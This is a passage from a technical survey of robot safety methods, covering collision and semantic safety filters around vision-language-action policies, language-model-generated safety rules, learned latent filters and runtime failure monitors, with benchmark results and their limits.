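With $w = 2$ m/s, $\alpha = 2$ per second and a distance of 30 centimetres, the arm would have to retreat at 1.4 m/s, which an arm limited to 1 m/s can't do. Starting to retreat earlier only delays the contact, since the hand is faster than the arm. Engineers can raise the arm's speed limit, but this makes the arm more dangerous when the map is wrong.

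Sometimes no permitted movement is safe, for example when a child stands on one side of the arm and a pan of boiling water on the other. A filter can then no longer guarantee safety, and filters differ greatly in what they do next. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops the arm. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* relaxes the safety constraint because its design cannot ensure in advance that a solution exists. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) carries out the policy's original action and records the event.

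Generating more proposals from the policy does not solve the problem. Bolla found that in 43% of the decisions where the VLA's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe, so the filter needed movements from outside the policy, such as lifting the arm. The filter was also far too slow. Simulating the alternatives took 5 to 8 seconds on average, while the robot carried out each decision in a quarter of a second.

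### How filters perform around real policies

The original LIBERO tasks are a poor test of these filters because the arm rarely meets an obstacle. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target or directly in the arm's path. The resulting 32 scenes each have 50 random layouts, so a full test has 1,600 runs.

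The AEGIS filter uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to name the most dangerous obstacle. It then fits an ellipsoid around that object from depth data and applies a CBF to the gripper. With the VLA π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then covered the target.

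Wilkinson and colleagues repeated the comparison under their own rules, with stricter collision detection, and added their full-body filter, VLPSA. They gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle, so its results no longer include mistakes by the vision-language model. All figures are percentages of the 1,600 runs.

| Filter around π0.5 | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
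|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
| AEGIS | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| VLPSA, ignoring held objects | 76.7 | 52.2 | 38.0 |
| VLPSA | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

Much of VLPSA's advantage comes from protecting the held object. With VLPSA, the robot collided in 8.8% of runs, a third of the rate with AEGIS, but it completed no more tasks safely than with AEGIS. On tasks where the target object varies, it completed 39.0%, compared with 49.5% under the unfiltered policy. Completions without a collision nearly doubled, though, from 20.8% to 38.2%, so over-caution alone doesn't explain the lower total. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that some failures were unnecessary, especially when the arm held an object and needed a longer detour than the VLA had planned.

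Averages also hide large differences between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applied safety constraints while the VLA was generating its actions. Across eight scenes from the same group of tasks, the share of runs without collisions ranged from 46% to 100%. In one of these scenes, the robot completed no more tasks even though the average run grew from 173 steps to 484, a delay that a household would notice every day.

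### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start. Park and colleagues wanted to update the map continuously, which requires knowing at each moment which object the arm is supposed to touch. They infer this from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the output. In one part of π0.5, these weights concentrate on the object the arm is heading for. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle. Its calculations take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

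Another test added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and 27% with the filter that reads the robot's target from attention weights. When obstacles stood still, the simpler filter had fewer collisions (21% of runs compared with 27%), but it got the obstacle's position from the simulator. Reading the target from attention can also cause new failures. If the weights point to the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object. If they are ambiguous, it treats the whole scene as an obstacle, including the object the robot was told to pick up.

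Agarwal extended AEGIS to cover the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, using five ellipsoids, and tracked the hazard from camera images. Across six conditions, most of them with a moving hazard, collisions fell from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original AEGIS. The share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

In a separate test with static hazards, guarding the extra links without tracking reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. The filter was also over-cautious in this test. The robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 21.9% of runs, compared with 1.5% for the unfiltered policy. This comparison slightly exaggerates the filter's over-caution, because the unfiltered robot hit the hazard in 83% of runs, leaving few runs in which it could avoid the hazard and still fail the task.

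### Why a method with a proof still collides

AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will not touch the obstacle. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. But to remove stray readings, the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which on a saucepan could well include the handle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, including this trimming and misidentified obstacles. They add that the rest of the arm has no protection.

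Perception errors can't explain all the collisions. When Agarwal gave the five-ellipsoid filter the hazard's exact shape and true motion, the collision rate in one condition fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%. Several other assumptions were still false: the upper arm and elbow had no protection, the filter only approximated how the links would move, and it held each command for a twentieth of a second, although the proof assumes continuous correction. The collision count is also strict, because it includes any run in which the hazard shifts by more than about a millimetre, even if the arm never touched it. Counting only direct contacts lowers the rate across all six conditions from 27.3% to 13.2%.

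VLPSA covers the whole arm and had noiseless depth data in simulation, so in principle it should never collide. Wilkinson and colleagues found that some obstacles were never in view and that held objects sometimes slipped a long way in the gripper. The simulator caused further collisions because it calculates contact with simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible object. When the arm touched an invisible edge, it no longer followed the commanded speed, and the error could carry it into the visible object. They had already excluded contacts in which the visible shapes stayed apart and nothing moved. The remaining 8.8% therefore includes both gaps in protection and collisions caused by a simulator fault that wouldn't occur in a real kitchen.

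The proof applies only when its assumptions hold, so none of these collisions contradicts it. After a collision, engineers can check those assumptions to look for the cause, a starting point that a purely learned safeguard doesn't give them.

### What the tests leave out

SafeLIBERO contains no people, and its arm is bolted down. The hazards in Agarwal's moving tests travel at 5 centimetres per second, and the filter updates their position every quarter of a second, so they move about a centimetre between updates. A toddler walking at 1 metre per second would move 25 centimetres in that time. Once a hazard had moved 5 centimetres from the filter's estimate, only 28% of the filter's benefit remained. Park and colleagues also chose obstacles that move more slowly than the arm.

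The tests on real robots are encouraging but small. Agarwal's arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. Wilkinson and colleagues showed an arm completing two tasks in one continuous trial while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. Two LiDARs and two stereo cameras in that trial covered a space 1.5 metres across from several sides. A robot that walks through a flat carries its own sensors, so its body, the furniture and the laundry in its arms block much more of the view. Unlike a bolted-down arm, it also has to keep its balance while the filter corrects its arm.

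## Hazards that depend on meaning, context and history

A safety filter whose unsafe set contains only collisions would let a robot carry hot tea over a child's head, as long as the arm and mug touched nothing. To prevent this, the unsafe set must account for what is in the mug and who is underneath. A semantic hazard is a danger that depends on what things are or mean, not on geometry alone. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Ordinary requests also carry unspoken conditions. Someone who says "clean the kitchen" expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia.

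### From physical to semantic hazards

Sinha and colleagues describe physical and semantic hazards as a spectrum with no clear boundary between them. Its two axes are how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the unsafe act and the harm. The table applies these axes to some household cases, with rough estimates of the delay.

| Act | What the robot must know | Time until harm |
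|---|---|---|
| The arm swings into a child | Positions and speeds | None |
| Hot tea passes over a child and spills | That the tea is hot and a child is below | Half a second |
| Bleach goes into a bucket of ammonia | What both containers hold | Seconds to minutes |
| A guest is served peanuts | The guest's allergy, which no camera shows | Minutes to hours |
| A blanket stays on a space heater | What the heater does, and when it will be on | Minutes to hours |

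The unsafe set is hard to write down because it depends on context. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all context-dependent constraints, and extremely hard to define a state that captures both the physics of a scene and its meaning. Harm can also be delayed. A recording of a robot laying a blanket on a heater may end long before the fire starts, so it looks like a success. A filter that simulates only the next ten seconds would also miss the hazard.

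### The lamp cord and the paint cloth

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher close to the table's edge. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher to the floor by the cord.

This case doesn't fit the definition of a semantic hazard well. The danger comes mostly from the geometry of where the cord runs, and the harm follows within a second or so. A complete physical model of the scene would predict the fall. But the robot's map may lack the cord, because depth cameras often miss cables, and an ordinary collision filter has no term for one object pulling another. A filter built for physical hazards can therefore miss a hazard that lies close to the physical end of both axes.

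In another of their thought experiments, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so its appearance doesn't show whether any paint remains. Even with a perfect description of the visible scene, the robot couldn't judge whether the cloth is safe to use on the chair, because that depends on what happened earlier.

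Tsai and colleagues suggest testing robots on pairs of runs that differ in only one fact. In the lamp example, the request, lamp and pitcher stay the same and only the cord's routing changes. In the cloth example, the final scene stays the same, but the earlier cleaning was verified, interrupted or merely recorded as complete. These pairs also give a more practical definition, in which a hazard goes beyond collision geometry if two scenes with the same clearances call for different actions. A robot that moves the lamp the same way in both runs has missed or ignored the cord, unless that motion is safe in both cases.

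### Keeping a protection valid

Tsai and colleagues use "protection validity" to mean whether the limits a robot currently obeys still express the safety requirement, given the present situation and its history. They distinguish this from "viability", which is whether the robot can still obey those limits. For example, the requirement "don't scald anyone" may stay the same all day, but the limits that follow from it change whenever someone refills a mug or a child enters the room.

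A robot can lift a restriction too early. If the child walks behind the sofa, the child is out of the camera's view but can still reach the tea. Tsai and colleagues therefore propose a safety memory that stores each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for it and the evidence needed to lift it. The restriction on using the cloth would remain even if the robot had started rinsing it or the task record listed it as "cleaned". The robot would have to check that same cloth, wash it again, pick one known to be clean or ask. In the lamp case, it would look at the cord from another angle before moving anything.

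The memory also has to record who is allowed to change a restriction. If a guest asks the robot to fetch something from a room that the homeowner has closed to it, the request should not lift the restriction.

The proposal has two difficulties. A hot glass and a cold one can look almost identical, so a robot with only cameras may never get the evidence it needs to lift a restriction. A robot that keeps every restriction until it has such evidence will also accumulate restrictions over the day and ask for help often, though Tsai and colleagues report no experiments that show how often. Parts of the idea already exist elsewhere. According to Tsai and colleagues, the SafeManip benchmark includes a rule against touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool until the tool has been sanitised, but it reads the tool's state from the simulator. SafeMem keeps a record of objects and their relationships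 after they leave the camera's view, and its developers have tried it on a real robot arm.

### Language models that write rules and judge scenes

A language model has absorbed a great deal of text about allergies, bleach and toddlers, so one approach is to ask it whether an instruction is acceptable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well this works, and generated safety rules along the way:

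1. A program takes an ordinary picture of a home or office from robot recordings.
2. A vision-language model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws it.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones.
4. Software merges the rules into a list, which the researchers call a constitution. A language model then looks for situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule.
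5. In use, a model receives the constitution, an image and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction breaks the rules.

Another part of the benchmark starts from injury reports by American emergency departments. Human votes supply the correct answers.

Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human votes on 83.6% of the questions. With a generated constitution of 128 rules, it agreed on 87.7%, while random answers scored 53%. (The paper's headline figure of 84.3% averages the 87.7% with the result of a test in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad.) The 128 rules, about 300,000 characters long, improved agreement only a little under normal conditions. A two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person, amended once, did slightly better at 88.8%. These gains may be slightly inflated, because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer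 question, whether the instruction was "undesirable".

Rules also produced new mistakes. In a live test, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution works only when combined with common sense about what each rule is for.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for predicting how a proposed action would change the risk and 66% for predicting how severe the remaining risk would be. Every family of models did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

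The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. A typical prompt said that each arm could carry 10 kg and asked the model to point at the objects the robot was allowed to lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers included a forbidden object. After training on 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models made this error less often than all the others, so part of this weakness can be fixed with little data.

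When asked to identify the last moment when a robot could still have prevented the injury in each video, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

Those models date from September 2025. Google's current reasoning model for robots beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). It stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. In a related test of finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it reached 91.3% accuracy with an average error of 0.96 seconds. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks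 and asks a person when it is uncertain.

A judge of this kind has only a success rate on a particular set of questions, which is not a guarantee. It also evaluates instructions. A model that considers only the instruction would approve "Move the lamp", which breaks no sensible rule, even when the lamp's cord is around the pitcher.

### Turning meaning into forbidden space

Another approach uses the language model only to decide which regions are dangerous, and leaves enforcement to a CBF filter. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for a robot arm. The system combines 50 to 200 depth images into a map of labelled objects, then prompts a language model, GPT-4o, about each object in turn. For example, if the arm is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop on the table, the system prompts GPT-4o to judge whether it is unsafe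 to hold the cup above, under or around the laptop, whether the arm should be cautious nearby, and whether it may rotate the cup.

The software converts the model's answers into regions that the gripper must not enter. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and encloses the result in a smooth surface. Where the model indicates caution, the filter reduces how fast the arm may approach this surface, to a quarter of the normal rate in one demonstration. If the arm is holding a dry sponge, the model lists no such regions and the arm may pass freely over the laptop.

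Brunke and colleagues had a person steer the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. The table shows the average share of time the arm violated at least one limit for four of these combinations.

| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
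| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter did not prevent the robot from holding a candle flame under a balloon, because doing so requires no contact. The semantic filter also worked with learned policies in a kitchen, where it kept a metal cup out of a microwave and a pressurised spray can off a stove.

The zeros show that the filter enforced its limits, but not that the limits were correct. Brunke and colleagues checked the limits against more than 50 that people had written. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, the language model found 99% of the human-written limits, but only 60% of the limits it proposed were correct. When asked for all the limits at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. The researchers had adjusted their prompt until it was accurate enough on validation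 data, so the model may perform worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Unnecessary limits are safer than missed dangers, but if four in ten limits are unnecessary, they could block much of the worktop in a small kitchen.

The mathematical proof now guarantees only that the gripper stays out of the regions the software drew, under the usual assumptions about sensors and motors. Whether those regions include every harmful state depends on the language model and has to be tested empirically. The limit on tilting is weaker still, because the filter can relax it in favor of other goals. A strict limit could leave the robot with no permitted movement. The scenes were also static, so the tests did not cover situations such as a child walking under the cup.

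### CORE: rules for places the robot has never seen

Brunke and colleagues mapped each scene in advance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots that starts without a map and generates its rules along the way. A vision-language model generates short expressions from the current camera image, such as AROUND(wet floor sign) or BETWEEN(traffic cones). A second network finds the named objects in the image. The software marks the corresponding pixels as safe or unsafe, for example by widening the outline of the sign or filling in the space between the cones. It then uses depth measurements to transfer the pixels to a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points recorded there were safe, and a CBF filter keeps the robot out of all other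 cells.

In 30 of 60 simulated runs in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street, the robot's goal lay beyond a boundary it should not cross. CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of those runs, compared with 16.6% for a version that wrote its rules before seeing the place and 0% for a plain collision filter. In the other 30 runs, the robot had no reason to stop, and CORE let it finish in 96.6% of them.

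On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, 13 of the 15 with a forbidden goal and 13 of the 15 without one. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model wrote an overly strict rule that blocked a harmless route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. The filter enforced every boundary it was given. The weak point was therefore perception, mostly in matching a correct rule to the right area of floor.

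Ravichandran and colleagues don't claim certainty. They calculate that the robot will avoid unsafe regions on at least 90% of its journeys. The central idea is that a robot approaching a hazard gets several looks at it. If each look detects the hazard with probability $m$ and the looks are independent, the chance of missing it $k$ times in a row is

$$(1-m)^k .$$

The vision-language model described unsafe regions correctly in 85% of test images and needed 4.1 seconds per image. Suppose the robot starts with 4 metres of safe floor around it. At 0.5 m/s, it can process about two images before it crosses that distance, and the chance of missing the hazard in both is $0.15^2$, or 2.3%. At 0.25 m/s, it can process about four, and the chance of missing the hazard in all of them falls to 0.05%. Driving slowly therefore reduces the risk from errors of interpretation as well as shortening braking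 distances.

Successive images are not independent, since a sign hidden by glare in one is probably hidden in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume a lower detection rate and reserve a third of the permitted 10% for situations in which the model never recognises the hazard. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these estimates, which come from 100 images from their own experiments. It also requires the system to recognise a dangerous region before the robot enters it. In two of the three simulated failures, the model recognised the danger too late.

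The grid's safety ratings can become outdated. If a cell has collected 200 safe points and someone then mops the floor and puts up a sign, the formula still rates the cell as safe until it has collected more than 200 unsafe points. Ravichandran and colleagues leave environments that change over time to future work. A 90% guarantee is also modest for a home, where it would allow five violations a day if the robot made 50 journeys.

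### Learning what an unsafe outcome looks like

Some hazards are hard to express as a region at all. A stack of plates becomes unstable gradually, and whether a pitcher topples depends on how full it is. Latent safety filters learn such outcomes from examples. A network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictive model learns how each action changes that state. A classifier, trained on moments labelled as failures or not, gives every latent state $s$ a score $h(s)$, which is negative for a failure. The filter then applies the reachability idea to these learned quantities:

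$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\right\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state. Take a pitcher that has tipped past its balance point but has not yet fallen. The classifier may still give it a score of +0.2. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.5, then $V = -0.5$, and the filter should have intervened earlier.

The predictive model predicts an outcome for every action, including actions unlike anything in its training data, and a prediction with no basis in the data may still look safe. Some versions therefore treat a prediction as a failure when it is too uncertain, for example when several separately trained copies of the model give different predictions. This keeps the robot close to what its data cover but leads to more refusals in a home full of new objects.

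A latent filter normally covers one fixed kind of failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". Part of the VLA π0.5 turns the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions into 2,048 numbers. A second network uses these numbers to estimate how close to failure each action would eventually bring the robot. It learned this through practice in a simulator, without a separate predictive model. If the policy's action would bring the robot too close to failure by this estimate, the filter samples alternatives and picks the acceptable one most similar to the original.

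In simulation, the filter reduced collisions but also made the robot worse at its tasks. When the arm had to place a block without touching the named objects, collisions fell from 76% to 46% of runs, but successful placements fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. Poor vision explains only part of this, because the filter still allowed collisions in 46% and 48% of runs when it had the exact positions of all objects. The filter did respond to the sentence, though. In a placing test with one forbidden and one permitted object, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and reached the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, collisions with the forbidden one doubled to 52%.

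Training such a filter requires something to label the failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could do this, using 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a protected object and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8% of all images correctly but caught only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 52.8%. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but also flagged 64.4% of the harmless images, and two models caught no failures at all. Even the most accurate model flagged 4.8% of the harmless images. At ten images a second, that would be about one false alarm every two seconds if the errors were independent. The comparison doesn't include Gemini Robotics ER 2, which may do better.

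Tabbara and colleagues therefore used exact distances from the simulator as labels, which aren't available in a real home. They state that their filter provides no guarantees. A latent filter learns both the unsafe set and which states lead to it, so an error in either can let a harmful action through. Their filter also received only the current observation, so it would produce the same output for a folded cloth whether or not there was still paint inside.

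## Detecting at run time that a policy is about to fail

A runtime monitor tracks a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Developers can build one without listing every harmful state, which nobody could do for a home. But they get measured error rates rather than a proof that holds whatever the policy proposes.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Papers on monitoring use "anomaly", "uncertainty" and "failure" loosely. The words cover four different conditions, and each can occur without the other three:

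- Unfamiliar input: a robot trained on white and grey towels gets a green one. It folds the towel correctly, and the policy proposes nearly the same movement every time.
- Uncertain policy: the people who recorded the demonstrations reached for a certain mug from many angles. The policy's proposals for that mug are scattered, but any of them would work.
- Predicted task failure: the gripper is heading for a point two centimetres beside the handle of a familiar mug. Every proposal contains the same mistake, and the gripper will close harmlessly on air.
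- Predicted harm: the robot sets hot tea on a low table, exactly as in the demonstrations. The task succeeds, but a three-year-old can reach the mug.

Most monitors measure one of the first two conditions to predict the third. Few address harm directly, apart from the learned hazard models covered in the previous section. In the training data for a typical failure detector, a dropped sponge and a dropped knife have the same label, and the tea on the low table counts as a success.

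### Measuring how new an observation is

One way to measure novelty is random network distillation (RND). Developers create a neural network with random weights, leave it unchanged, and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs are similar for observations like those in the training data and tend to differ for others, so the size of the difference serves as a novelty score. Another score, logpZO, uses a network that transforms familiar observations into random noise centred on zero. If the result for a new observation is far from zero, the observation is probably unfamiliar.

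*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores used to detect failures, most of which measure novelty. The paper's framework, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs, because policies fail in too many ways to collect examples of each. For example, one policy that had to put a square on a peg sometimes dropped it too early or too late, sometimes left it tilted in one of several ways, and sometimes never picked it up.

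Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that a monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags every run, or none, gets 50%. Using whichever failure score worked best in each setting, FAIL-Detect averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Developers have to choose a failure score before they know which will work best, so they should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

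### Measuring whether proposed movements agree

Many policies start from random noise and can output a different action chunk each time they process the same image. The Sentinel monitor uses this in a score called STAC, which works as follows:

1. The policy outputs many chunks for the current observation, for example 256.
2. The robot carries out the beginning of one chunk, and the policy outputs 256 new ones.
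3. The old and new chunks partly cover the same future moments. The monitor calculates how much the two sets of movements differ there.
4. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing.

STAC can raise a false alarm when a policy settles on one of several valid actions. Suppose half the chunks go left around a chair and half go right. Once the robot has moved a little to the right, all the new chunks go right, so the new set differs sharply from the old one. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also found that adding up scores over a whole run detects failures late, largely because failed runs last longer and so have higher totals.

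Their alternative to variance is entropy, which is low when the proposals fall into a few tight groups. Suppose four of eight proposals pass 20 centimetres to the left of an obstacle's centre and four pass 20 centimetres to the right. Their variance is 400 cm². If the eight are instead spread evenly across that range, with some heading straight for the obstacle, the variance is only about 131 cm², so the more decisive policy wrongly appears more uncertain. Entropy is correctly lower for the two groups. If we sort the proposals into eight bins, it is 1 bit for the two groups and 3 bits for the even spread.

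Measuring disagreement doesn't help when all the proposals share the same mistake. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy from different random starting weights and used their disagreement to predict failure. The predictions scored 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

### Classifying a policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that uses a VLA's internal activations just before it computes its actions. In several VLAs, these activations moved into a similar region during failures, even on different tasks. A small network learns to recognise that region from runs labelled as successes or failures, and the network adds less than a millisecond per step.

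The main test was whether the detector works on tasks absent from its training data. In simulation, the detector gave a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one with a probability of about 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative reached 0.74 on new tasks, while logpZO fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Novelty scores such as logpZO are at a disadvantage on new tasks because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. The new tasks came from the same simulators as the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the detector would work equally well in a new home.

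### Combining signals

FIPER, the monitor developed by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if, over a short recent period, the observations have been unfamiliar and the proposed actions have been scattered. It is meant to ignore unfamiliar objects that the policy can handle, such as a green towel. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs, which makes that version useless in practice.

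*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the next actions will do. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current images. Another predicts how the proposed actions will change the first network's summary of the scene, and the monitor scores that predicted summary too. When the researchers swapped in actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so the actions carry useful information.

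They also compared ReAP with earlier monitors on ten long simulated tasks, using the VLA π0. The table gives averages over five alarm thresholds. The share of successful runs flagged is calculated from the published accuracies and counts of detected failures. Alarm times are measured from the start of the failure, as a percentage of the run's length, and cover only the failures each monitor caught. Computing times include the 67 milliseconds that a similar policy, π0.5, takes for its own computation.

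| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before | 224 ms |
| RND | 84% | 9% | 4.4% after | 83 ms |
| logpZO | 84% | 12% | 9.7% after | 77 ms |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after | 225 ms |
| SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before | 81 ms |

STAC warns early mainly because it raises an alarm in most runs. ReAP is the only monitor in the table that warns early with few false alarms, but it misses more failures than the others. Its low false-alarm rate also depends on the policy. When OpenVLA ran the same tasks, ReAP flagged about 27% of successful runs.

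New tasks remain difficult for all of these methods. When Liu and colleagues held three tasks back from training, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68%, and the other monitors scored between 59% and 66%. Accuracy was this low even with alarm thresholds set using runs of the new tasks, which a robot facing an unexpected request wouldn't have. On a real robot, with a separate monitor trained for each task, ReAP reached 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The system recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so the test doesn't show whether acting on them would have helped.

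### Learned safety values that also correct the robot

TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum's monitor, detects trouble and tries to correct it. At each step, it scores whether the target is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network weights the three scores according to the phase of the task, since the gripper hides an object while grasping it. Another network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the lowest combined score still to come if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $Q$ is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the action in small steps, in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, until $Q$ is no longer negative or ten attempts have failed.

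The network learned from about 500 runs per task in a photorealistic copy of the scene, roughly 40% of them failures, so the real robot didn't have to crash to provide examples. On two real tabletop tasks with disturbances, the robot succeeded in 20–25% of runs without the monitor and in all 50 runs per task with it. (One of the lower figures, 25% of 50 runs, isn't a whole number of runs, so the baseline is approximate.)

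That is a large improvement, but only under narrow conditions. The objects moved by no more than 5 centimetres and turned by no more than 30 degrees, and the predictions became unreliable beyond those limits. The simulated copy also predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The "safety" value $Q$ predicts only whether the robot will complete its grasp, and none of the three scores accounts for people.

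### Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor produces a score and needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction derives this threshold from successful calibration runs. Let $s_t$ be the score at time $t$, and let $S = \max_t s_t$ be the highest score in a run. A developer records $n$ successful runs and sorts their highest scores from smallest to largest, $S_{(1)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$.

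Now the robot completes another successful run, with highest score $S_{n+1}$. The method assumes that the $n+1$ runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Apart from ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, the developer uses the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold:

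$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P\big(S_{n+1} > S_{(k)}\big) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score recorded. The new run exceeds it only if it has the highest score of all 20, which has a probability of 5%. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each real task, and with ten runs the lowest false-alarm rate this rule can guarantee is 1 in 11.

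A constant threshold does not account for scores normally rising during difficult phases such as grasping. Developers therefore often use part of the calibration data to estimate the average score $\mu_t$ and its typical spread $m_t$ at each moment. For every remaining run, they compute the largest value of $(s_t - \mu_t)/m_t$. They apply the ranking argument to these values as before to get a number $q$, and the alarm sounds whenever $s_t > \mu_t + q\,m_t$.

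Setting a separate 95% limit for each moment is simpler, but it can cause false alarms in far more than 5% of successful runs, because a single crossing at any moment triggers an alarm. If a run had 100 independent moments, each with a 1% chance of a crossing, 63% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. FIPER's main results use separate limits of this kind, which its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover. This helps explain why it flagged 35% of successful runs when the nominal false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, false alarms fell to 16% of successful runs, but the monitor caught only 72% of failures. The 16% includes runs under changed conditions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

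The probability that the monitor raises any alarm during a new successful run is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, provided that run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches, so a monitor that assigns random scores could satisfy it.

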